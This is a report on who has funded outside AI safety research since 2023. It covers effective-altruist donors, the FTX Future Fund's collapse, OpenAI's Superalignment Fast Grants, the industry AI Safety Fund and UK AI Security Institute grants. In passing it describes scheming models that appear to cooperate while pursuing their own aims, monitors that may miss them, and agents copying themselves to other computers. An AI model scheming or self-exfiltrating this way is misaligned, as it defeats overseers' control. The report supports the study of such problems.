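# Funders of AI safety outside effective altruism since 2023

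## AI safety funding up to 2023 and what counts as a funder outside effective altruism

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, especially those more capable than today's. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study the computations inside them, and look for training methods that make them follow their users' intentions. Some work for the companies that build AI. The rest, whose work is called outside safety research, are at universities, nonprofits and small companies and depend mostly on grants. Until 2023, most of those grants came from donors linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that began around 2010 and uses evidence and cost-effectiveness to decide where donations and careers do the most good. Reducing risk from advanced AI is one of its main causes.

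Since 2023, AI companies, the British government, and the foundation of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy have also begun to fund outside safety research. How much difference this makes depends on the field's earlier funding and on what makes a funder independent of effective altruism.

### What the research costs, and why donors pay for it

Staff are the main expense in AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post updated in January 2025, estimates that a researcher costs an employer about twice their gross salary once payroll tax, insurance, office space, travel and computing are included. This is a rough average based on the tax returns of two safety nonprofits. Total spending was 1.6 times the wage bill at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. At the salaries AI companies paid, the estimate comes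 to between $400,000 and $600,000 a year for one safety researcher at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Beginners cost far less. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, took about 60 people in the summer of 2023 for under $1 million.

The same post multiplies these costs by the estimated size of each company's safety team, which ranged from 5 to 40 people. The total for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The author thought this was conservative because the companies probably spent much more on computing than nonprofits did. The main donors still gave more than twice the $32 million estimate in 2023.

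Outside research would still be needed if AI companies expanded their safety teams, because companies choose what their employees study. A company has a commercial reason to fund research that makes a model follow users' instructions, since a model that nobody can steer is hard to sell. It has much less reason to fund research that has no commercial use or whose results might delay a product. The need for outside work is clearest in testing, because an independent evaluation convinces more people than a developer's evaluation of its own model. In 2023, one of the EA-linked funders gave $882,000 to Apollo Research and $325,000 to the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR. Both groups test models made by companies that do not employ them.

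Donors also pay to train people whom the companies then hire. Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that grew into MATS, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The programme now takes around 100 people in each cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, many of them at large AI companies and government institutes. Some of these alumni would presumably have entered the field without it.

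Governments fund most basic science, but they paid little for AI safety research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a best guess of about $1 million in a typical year for academic funding from outside EA. Its estimates range from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much research on robust or transparent machine learning counts as safety research. Another forum writer, using a looser definition, had estimated that academia contributed about as much as EA. But many of the university groups working on the risks of advanced AI relied on EA grants. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, for example, had an $11 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

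### The funders as they stood in 2023

Worldwide spending on AI safety was about $9 million a year when the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* appeared in 2017. By 2019, effective altruist (EA) sources alone were spending about $40 million, according to 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity. Four funders dominated the years up to 2023. The estimates below come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which is based on the funders' published grant lists. They are now out of date, because the EA-linked total has since grown several times over.

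| Funder | Main source of the money | Median AI safety grant | Estimated AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $257,000 | $46 million in 2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 | $30 million in 2023 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Individual donors and Open Philanthropy | $25,000 | $4.3 million in 2023 |
| FTX Future Fund | The FTX cryptocurrency exchange | no estimate | $32 million, February to August 2022 |

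Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives away the fortune that Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. He and his wife, Tuna, give it through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and its own staff choose the grants. Its average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, more than six times the median, so a few large awards made up most of the money. These included $14.5 million in 2022 for a group of alignment projects, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, and $6.9 million in 2023 for Epoch, which measures trends in AI.

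The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications, a changing group of independent assessors recommends grants, and the donor then pays. The assessors use Tallinn's published priorities as a guide but may depart from them. According to a copy of SFF's homepage on Longterm Wiki, yearly totals rose from $2 million in 2019 to $20 million in 2021, fell to $16 million in 2022 and reached $33 million in 2023.

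The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It funded people whom the two larger funders overlooked because of their size, such as a student who wanted six months to learn the field or a researcher with no employer. Part of the money it distributed came from other funders. Open Philanthropy supplied 40% to 45% of its income in 2022, depending on which of the LTFF's own figures one uses.

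The three funders other than the defunct FTX fund gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023. About 95% of that came through Open Philanthropy and SFF, so most of it came from two fortunes.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund was briefly a third funder. The FTX Foundation launched it in February 2022; Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. According to *Future Fund*, an entry in the EA Forum's online encyclopedia, the fund's team meant to distribute at least $100 million by the end of the year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead ran it with four colleagues, including William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism. The fund gave about $100 million, roughly a third of it to AI safety. Its AI safety grants, made in about six months, came to some 70% of what Open Philanthropy would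 spend in the field in all of 2023. The largest included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit, to build a research assistant, and $1.5 million to a mathematician at Cornell for alignment theory.

FTX ran out of money in November 2022. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported the next day, and their open letter warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Many recipients of donations made after 11 August had to return them in the bankruptcy, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which excludes that period from the fund's total for this reason.

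FTX's collapse also affected people who had never applied to it for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its threshold for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects of its kind, and FTX must have contributed a good deal to that drop. In the fund's *April 2023* (2023), its managers estimated that under the new threshold they would have turned down 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. They were spending about $1 million a month that spring and held $993,000 in reserve on 3 July, about one month's grants. To depend less on Open Philanthropy, they used a temporary scheme in which Open Philanthropy itself added two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

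### Three questions to ask of a funder

This report calls a funder EA-linked if its money or its choice of grants comes mainly from people or institutions in the EA movement. A non-EA funder gets its money from a government, an AI company, or a donor without such ties. These labels are for convenience, and some funders would dispute them. SFF, for instance, describes its purpose as the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life without mentioning the movement, though Tallinn's money has gone to the Centre for Effective Altruism, among many other bodies.

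The labels "EA" and "non-EA" also don't work for programmes where a government provides the money and EA people choose the grants, or the reverse. It is more informative to ask whose money each programme uses, who chooses the grants, and who receives them.

Whoever supplies the money could end the programme by withdrawing it. Which ideas get funded depends on who writes the call for proposals, before anyone ranks the applicants, as well as on who does the ranking. The choice of recipients matters because EA money could stop. A new funder that supports groups already dependent on EA grants makes those groups more secure. One that supports university laboratories that never depended on EA money widens the field, but does little for the existing groups if that money stops.

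A programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of American university science, shows why all three are needed. In February 2023 the NSF published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for research on machine-learning systems that stay safe in conditions their designers did not foresee. It offered $20 million over two fiscal years, in grants of up to $800,000 for small projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones. The logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures appeared beside the NSF's own at the head of the call, and Open Philanthropy's grant records show that it gave the NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers. The largest EA-linked funder therefore supplied a quarter of the money, and taxpayers supplied the rest.

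Under the programme's rules, NSF ran the peer review and chose the grants. Staff of the two donors could watch the process, read the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and receive the grantees' reports, but they could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. The donors probably had more influence over the programme's subject. NSF described the programme as building on the "joint goals" of all three partners, and the text goes beyond conventional engineering safety in places. For example, it raises concerns about systems that competently pursue objectives nobody intended, a long-standing worry of EA-funded researchers. It is impossible to tell from the outside whether NSF would have issued such a call without a partner.

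The first 11 awards in the NSF programme, worth $10.9 million, all went to universities or their research institutes, although American nonprofit laboratories could also apply. Judging by their summaries, most of the projects deal with robots, self-driving cars, power grids or reinforcement learning theory, and only two, one at Harvard and one led by the University of California, Los Angeles, are about generative AI. For an organisation such as Redwood Research, the programme was a poor substitute for Open Philanthropy.

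The programme therefore chose its winners independently and its money was mostly independent, but an EA-linked donor had helped to frame its subject. The public logo would have given readers a partly misleading picture of the programme's independence.

### The case for more funders

The FTX episode is the strongest argument for having more funders, because it shows that a large donor can vanish in a week. Donors also withdraw in an orderly way. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, $1.87 million. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* records this as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. Six months earlier the same donor had given the center $4 million. A year's notice is generous by the standards of philanthropy, but losing a donor is still a problem for an organisation if the field has only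 two large donors. The center survived, and Tallinn was still among its supporters in SFF's 2026 round.

A researcher whose salary depends on one donor may also hesitate to criticise that donor, or the companies and causes close to it. Cases are hard to document because the effect, if it exists, consists of things people did not say. Public statements can cost a grantee money, however. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant it had recommended for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, over statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest from the crowdfunding platform Manifund. This is not evidence that SFF punishes criticism of itself. Any funder may decline to back someone whose views it finds repugnant, but part of the case for having many funders is that one such decision should not settle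 whether the research happens.

Some donors cannot or will not support certain subjects or people. When the LTFF closed in August 2026, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. The NSF's public funding call excluded research on protecting AI systems from attackers and was open only to applicants based in the United States. Companies that fund outside safety research face a sharper conflict, because that research often consists of finding faults in their products. Adding funders helps only to the extent that they exclude different things.

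Some people in the field have doubted that money was the problem at all. An article from 80,000 Hours argued that AI safety was shorter of talent than of funds, because donors can raise money quickly but experienced researchers take much longer to develop. MATS's experience supports a version of this. Its summer 2023 programme was cheap to run, at under $1 million, and had 460 applicants for those 60 places, so beginners were plentiful. The likely shortage was of mentors and of people able to build such a programme. If that is right, a second Open Philanthropy would have bought less research in 2023 than its budget suggested. But this objection concerns the amount of money, not the number of donors. Four donors giving $20 million each would have provided no more than one giving $80 million, but the field would have been much less vulnerable to losing any one of them.

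### How to count the money

Comparisons between funders go wrong easily, and most of the errors make the total too large.

A commitment is money promised, often over several years, and a disbursement is money paid. Grant lists usually enter the whole promise in the year of the award. Open Philanthropy's $11 million for CHAI was to last five years but is listed under 2021, which makes funding look higher that year and lower in the next four. The Future Fund never paid its last grants. Some announcements do not become commitments. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post about gaps in the budgets of safety groups, mentions the fund as a promising new donor. According to Manifund, the money seems not to have materialised,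 and the plan is no longer on the fund's website.

Regranted money passes through two or more funders, each of which may report it. In 2023 the LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and gave out $6.67 million, so adding the two funders' totals counts the $3.1 million twice. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF for this reason. The NSF programme needs the same correction, because the post credits academia with $11 million for 2023, including $10 million from NSF, and part of the NSF money came from Open Philanthropy. Entering each dollar once, under the donor whose fortune or budget it first left, and treating all later funders as distributors avoids the double counting.

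Gifts of computing time are also hard to count because the giver sets the price. In October 2026, Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety of AI agents. Providing it probably costs Nvidia less than that, and a laboratory cannot pay salaries with it. Such gifts can also be counted twice, once in a company's own pledge and again in the announced total of a fund that several donors pay into. For these reasons, they belong in a separate column.

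Even a funder's own records can change. Manifund noticed that one of Coefficient Giving's funds listed $97 million of grants for 2025 in mid-September 2026 but $85 million two weeks later, apparently because staff had changed the date or category of some grants. The public list also omitted a $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving had announced in July.

The largest gaps between estimates come from differences in what they include. A reader's table in the comments under *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put the 2024 total at $189 million. That included $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021. The reader had assumed that the institute would sell the coins for about half their value and spend the proceeds over ten years, but its 2025 grants totalled $7.08 million. A later count, based on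 actual 2024 grants, put SFF's AI safety funding at $13.2 million out of $19.9 million for all purposes. SFF's homepage lists $41 million for the year, perhaps because it includes gifts that SFF helped to arrange outside its main round. The same count put Open Philanthropy's funding at $63.6 million, while a letter from Open Philanthropy's chief executive gives $46 million, which covers only grants from its technical research team.

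## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund, 2023 to 2025

AI companies began to fund outside safety research in an organised way in late 2023, about a year after the FTX Future Fund collapsed. On 25 October, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund, a programme of about $10 million that would mainly pay for tests of existing models. On 14 December, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt launched the Superalignment Fast Grants, also about $10 million, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Both programmes made awards, but neither became a lasting source of funding.

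### What OpenAI offered

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's word for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and the name of the team it had set up in 2023 to work on it. The usual way to make a model behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains it to give the kind of answer that people rate highly. OpenAI's launch post, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, gives an example of where this fails. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, people could not reliably judge whether it was safe to run, so their ratings would be of little use.

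OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and OpenAI said it was actively looking for newcomers. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund's median grant was $25,000.

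Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks. It asked grantees for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end. It planned to invite them to a Slack workspace with its researchers and to hold office hours. It also hoped to pay students their computing money directly, so that their universities would not decide how to spend it.

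### The research subjects

OpenAI's own researchers had started work on the first subject on its list, weak-to-strong generalization. People will be weak supervisors of a superhuman model, and nobody can yet test how well such supervision works. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which came out in the same month as the call, the researchers put a small model in the place of the human. They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. To find out how well the large model could do with perfect supervision, they trained another copy on correct answers. The score of that copy is the ceiling, and the measure of success is a fraction:

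performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the small supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling.

According to *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks when researchers used a GPT-2-level model to supervise it. It did much better than its supervisor but fell well short of its full ability. Part of the gain came from an extra training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. The term helped on most of the 22 language tasks.

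*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) later found that a strong model trained directly on a weak model's labels learns to copy the weak model's mistakes, which limits its accuracy. Using the strong model's existing knowledge to refine the labels gave better results. The experiments with GPT-4 may also make the method look better than it is, because GPT-4 had learned from text in which people explained how to do such tasks, and no such text will exist for tasks beyond human ability.

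Scalable oversight, also on OpenAI's list, means using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. With the million lines of code, for example, one model could flag suspicious passages and a person could examine only those. But the checking model may miss the same errors as the model under review, or have the same reasons to mislead.

OpenAI asked whether interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, could lead to an "AI lie detector". Such a detector would have to show from a model's internal activity that its answer differs from what it has worked out. The call for proposals also invited work on honesty, resistance to attack and testing methods.

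### Fifty awards and no second round

OpenAI funded 50 of about 2,700 proposals, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next-Generation AI Systems*. If OpenAI and Schmidt paid out the full $10 million, the average award was $200,000, near the bottom of the advertised range.

Virginia's grant, which was exactly that size, went to Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science, for a project related to the weak-to-strong question. Meng planned to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent labels, and how training should change as human knowledge changes. He would also compare human-written and AI-generated training data. Oxford's engineering department won a grant for interpretability to fund Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research under Philip Torr, a professor of computer vision and machine learning. The proposal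 was built around Venhoff's research plan. Both awards fit OpenAI's aim of drawing university machine-learning groups into alignment.

The papers that came out of the programme are harder to identify, because the universities announced their grants before the work was done. Research on weak-to-strong generalization certainly grew. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites at least 16 follow-up papers, on subjects from image recognition to mathematical theory. But Jianyuan Guo and colleagues posted the one on image models in February 2024, the month applications closed, so no Fast Grant can have paid for it. OpenAI's original paper would have led to follow-up work without any grants, so the count is weak evidence of what the $10 million achieved.

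OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after the deadline, and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that month. The grants continued, but the grantees had lost the group that was supposed to read their updates and answer their questions. *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), a reposted press release, dates Virginia's announcement to September, and the University of Oxford announced its grant on 13 November in *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024).

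OpenAI had also hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, but it appears to have run no second round of either the fellowship or the grants. The nearest successor came two years later, when OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker published an investigation into how OpenAI had dissolved its safety teams.

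The new fellowship offers a monthly stipend, computing and mentorship for less than five months, in return for full-time work and a substantial result such as a paper or dataset. Fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems and must use open models and public interfaces, according to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness*. Other developers have similar schemes. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) lists student placements at Google and its DeepMind unit, and academic grants and residencies at Microsoft and Meta, though much of that work is not specifically about safety. These schemes mostly support individuals for a few months, whereas a Fast Grant could support a laboratory's own project.

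### The AI Safety Fund's first year

The AI Safety Fund began as a project of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded earlier in 2023. The fund's donors were these four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (whose contribution the Forum later listed under Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor. Together they committed "over $10 million".

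The companies had a political reason to act, because earlier that year they had promised the White House that they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. The fund would therefore concentrate on evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, would run it with advice from a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers.

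The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024, to researchers it had approached, for developing new ways to test models for dangerous abilities. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* doesn't name the recipients or give amounts, but says the names would be released in July. The round was probably modest, because the fund had a little over $10 million and later spent more than $5 million on its second round.

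The AI Safety Fund began open competition for grants in November 2024, more than a year after its launch. Its *RFP* (2024), or request for proposals, on cybersecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project, and the fund hoped to make eight to ten awards across the two subjects. A third *RFP* (2024), with a limit of $500,000, followed in December. It covered identifying and testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and authenticating AI-made media. No project could last more than a year.

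### The second cohort

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients on 11 December 2025, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They shared more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. The fund accepted about one in ten proposals, five times the rate at the Fast Grants.

Morgan State University in Baltimore received a grant for an uplift study of cybersecurity work. Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people by giving the same tasks to a group with AI tools and a group without them. People with a chatbot may beat people with nothing simply by finding facts that any search engine would have given them, so the cybersecurity call suggested also comparing AI users with people who had internet access, ordinary software tools or an expert coach. Nemesys Insights, a company, also received a grant for an uplift study, combined with a benchmark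 for "ICS", presumably the industrial control systems that run power stations and factories.

Apollo Research won funding to build "black box scheming monitors" for AI agents. A model is scheming when it pursues its own aim while appearing to cooperate. A black-box monitor has to detect this from the model's messages and actions, without looking at its internal computations. Most organisations that use a commercial model cannot see those computations, so they need a monitor that works without them. Such a monitor may miss a model that schemes well, because the model may leave little trace in what it writes.

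SecureBio's project tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. This goes further than asking a model about dangerous subjects, because an agent that can order materials or operate software may remove obstacles that knowledge alone does not. The University of Illinois received money to assess the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and the University of Toronto received money to study whether groups of AI agents use sanctions to control one another's behavior.

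### Meridian closes

In June 2025, after the three calls had closed but before the winners were announced, the Meridian Institute said it was shutting down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The winners' names came out more than ten months after the last deadline, although some applicants may have heard privately much sooner.

The Frontier Model Forum has since narrowed the fund's purpose. Its page *AI Safety Fund*, as of August 2026, lists two rounds of grants, with the remaining money reserved for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". The Forum has not said how much remains. After two rounds of grants and running costs, the balance must be well under $5 million unless the donors have added money. Manifund's table of AI safety funders, updated in November 2026, does not list the AI Safety Fund.

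### Whose money, whose choice, whose research

The Fast Grants money was independent of effective altruism, since it came from OpenAI and Schmidt. OpenAI published only the joint total, so its own share is unknown. Most donors to the AI Safety Fund also had no ties to the movement, but Tallinn's contribution counts as EA-linked money, and an accurate tally would list it under his name, not the companies'. The Forum has not published individual contributions either.

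OpenAI selected the Fast Grants winners itself. In *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team who had earlier been one of the five people running the FTX Future Fund, wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen". His role does not make the programme EA-linked by the definition used here, because OpenAI supplied the staff and part of the money. But it helps explain why the call was about superhuman systems escaping human control, a concern that EA-linked donors had paid researchers to study for years. The AI Safety Fund focused more on dangers that the companies were already testing for, such as models helping with weapons or hacking.

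The two known Fast Grants went to university groups that could have found work in ordinary machine learning. Four of the 11 organisations in the AI Safety Fund's second cohort are universities. The rest are nonprofits and companies, some with ties to EA-linked funders. Apollo Research already had a grant from one of these funders, and FAR.AI is on the panel of outside organisations that SFF consults about its grants. For groups like these, the AI Safety Fund was a useful second donor. But it paid for a single project of at most a year, so it could not have replaced the grants that cover rent, managers and staff between projects.

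### Small sums beside the companies' own

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that a safety researcher at a leading company costs $400,000 to $600,000 a year. At that rate, each of the two programmes would have paid for 17 to 25 people for one year. The same money supports more people at a university, where it can fund doctoral students.

Four donors helped the companies pay for the $10 million AI Safety Fund, which had to last more than two years. The same amount would have covered less than four months of the leading safety teams' work, at the same post's estimate of about $32 million a year. Outside the companies, Manifund distributed $6 million in 2025, a little more than the second cohort's $5 million.

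The companies said the AI Safety Fund was meant to enable independent evaluation, which their own staff cannot provide. They can reasonably point out that their safety spending goes to in-house teams, and that a researcher with access to an unreleased model may achieve more per dollar than one without. But this would justify a small outside programme only if outsiders merely added to the same work.

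### Does the companies' money limit what researchers study?

A company that pays for research on its own products might turn away its critics. The AI Safety Fund stated in all three of its 2024 calls that it is "independent of its funders" and that critical views of those funders will not rule out a proposal. Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. The list of winners gives this some support, because some of the projects could produce results awkward for a developer, such as a monitor catching a leading model scheming or a study showing that the model makes hackers much more effective.

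The promise covers only the selection of proposals, and sponsors can have more influence earlier, when the rules are written. The fund said at the start that it would support only research on deployed versions of models, meaning those already released. This makes sense because outsiders can't study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and other researchers can repeat a test on a public one. But the results then arrive after the decision to release. A developer may use a model internally for months before that, and the fund's rules left testing during that period to the developer and whichever testers it invited.

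The calls were also for technical projects, mostly about what hostile users could do with a model or how agents might go wrong. These are real dangers that the companies also want to prevent. A study of whether a developer had kept its safety promises, or should have released a model, would not have qualified. Companies are unlikely to pay for such work, so other donors have to, and a field that relied on developers' money would probably do less of it.

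The fund's claim to independence rested largely on Meridian, the intermediary between the companies and the applicants. Since 2025 the companies' own industry body, the Forum, has run the fund. In a notice preserved in an unofficial copy of its website, the AI Safety Fund presented the change as an advantage because of the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". The Forum may well know better than Meridian did which problems are urgent, but it is a weaker guarantee of independence for a researcher whose results might embarrass one of its members. The announcement of the second cohort mentions "a rigorous review process" but doesn't say whether Meridian or the Forum made the final choice.

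The Fast Grants never had an intermediary. OpenAI's main safeguard was to ask for public results, which makes it harder to suppress unfavourable ones. There is no sign that OpenAI interfered with anyone's work. But the first subject on the list was an extension of its own research, and the programme as a whole was based on the assumption that companies would build superhuman AI and focused on how to make it safe, so it offered little to applicants who thought companies should not build it.

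Both programmes were limited most clearly by how long their sponsors stayed interested. OpenAI's ended after one round and the team behind it was gone within months, while the Forum narrowed its fund after two rounds. Researchers can adapt to a sponsor's choice of subjects more easily than to the end of its funding. OpenAI has since tried an arrangement that gives it less control, though it still decides whether to contribute again. It added £5.6 million to a pooled fund in which the UK AI Security Institute chooses the projects. OpenAI said that its contribution would not affect those choices, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

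## The UK AI Security Institute's grants, 2024 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three grant programmes since 2024. The largest is the Alignment Project, the pooled fund that OpenAI joined, and the other two are the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund. AISI is a government body with no AI product to sell, so its programmes avoid the conflict of interest in the companies' own schemes, but they have not proved much more durable.

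### An institute that does most of its research itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes. Its researchers mainly test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

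The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years (DSIT, 2025). The department described this as enough to maintain current operations. The budget is still large by international standards. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts the equivalent American agency's budget at $10 million a year.

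In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. The pledge came after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, which put pressure on governments, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists testing, research and technical standards as uses of the new money but earmarks none of it for outside researchers, so the institute may not award more grants.

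Grants have always been the smaller part of AISI's work. The three programmes total at most £36 million, announced over about two years, and partners paid for some of that. Even the full amount is little more than half of AISI's budget for one year. Unlike most grantees, the institute's own staff have access to models that companies have not yet released. Grants let AISI work with people whom a government department could hardly hire, such as a tenured economist who will give a project some of his time but won't become a civil servant.

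### The Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) spent its first months on the models themselves. In its 2024 call for proposals, *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, it argued that the danger also depends on the systems and infrastructure in which a model operates. For example, a diagnostic model may do well in every laboratory test and still cause harm in a hospital where doctors have stopped checking its answers.

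Universities, businesses and nonprofits submitted more than 300 applications to a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grant programme, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Two branches of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, ran the review. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82 proposals, which a panel assessed before AISI chose 20. Each winner received up to £200,000 for about a year's work, so the grants totalled no more than £4 million.

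In one winning project, the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard industries. A team at Ulster University is studying AI agents in judicial decisions. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are working on hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good either. Most AI systems rank options by a single score, so they cannot represent such cases. Philip Torr, whose doctoral student had won one of OpenAI's Fast Grants, co-leads a project on agents that operate a computer.

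Judging by their titles, only a few of the 20 deal with AI systems escaping human control, the danger that most concerned EA-linked donors. Nearly all the money went to British universities and public bodies. The programme was therefore independent of effective altruism in its funding, reviewers and recipients, but it did little for the groups that had relied on EA grants.

AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 as part of what the UK government called a £5 million programme. Awards ran from £50,000 to £200,000, so £5 million would fund 25 projects at the maximum award. According to AISI's *Grants*, universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply to work on problems such as cyber-attacks, AI misuse, ways around a model's safeguards, and failures in finance, healthcare or energy. Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the grant. AISI scientists,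 called "research sponsors", helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and AISI kept that method for its largest programme.

### The Alignment Project

The UK government announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, with over £15 million and nine partners, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project was to fund work on two questions set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. For example, a monitor that stops an agent from copying itself to another computer would help with the first, and a training method that reliably produces agents that never attempt it would help with the second.

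AISI wanted to attract researchers who had never worked on alignment, so it sorted the open problems by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. A complexity theorist or a psychologist could go directly to the relevant problems. It also pointed applicants to the research lists published by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

Universities and nonprofits could receive grants, typically of £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Companies could receive investment from private backers in exchange for shares, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The launch announcement does not say clearly whether the £15 million included Amazon's credits. If it did, the cash was closer to £10 million.

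#### How AISI chose the projects

Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. AISI staff judged these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and a proposal had to pass on all five. The timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the results.

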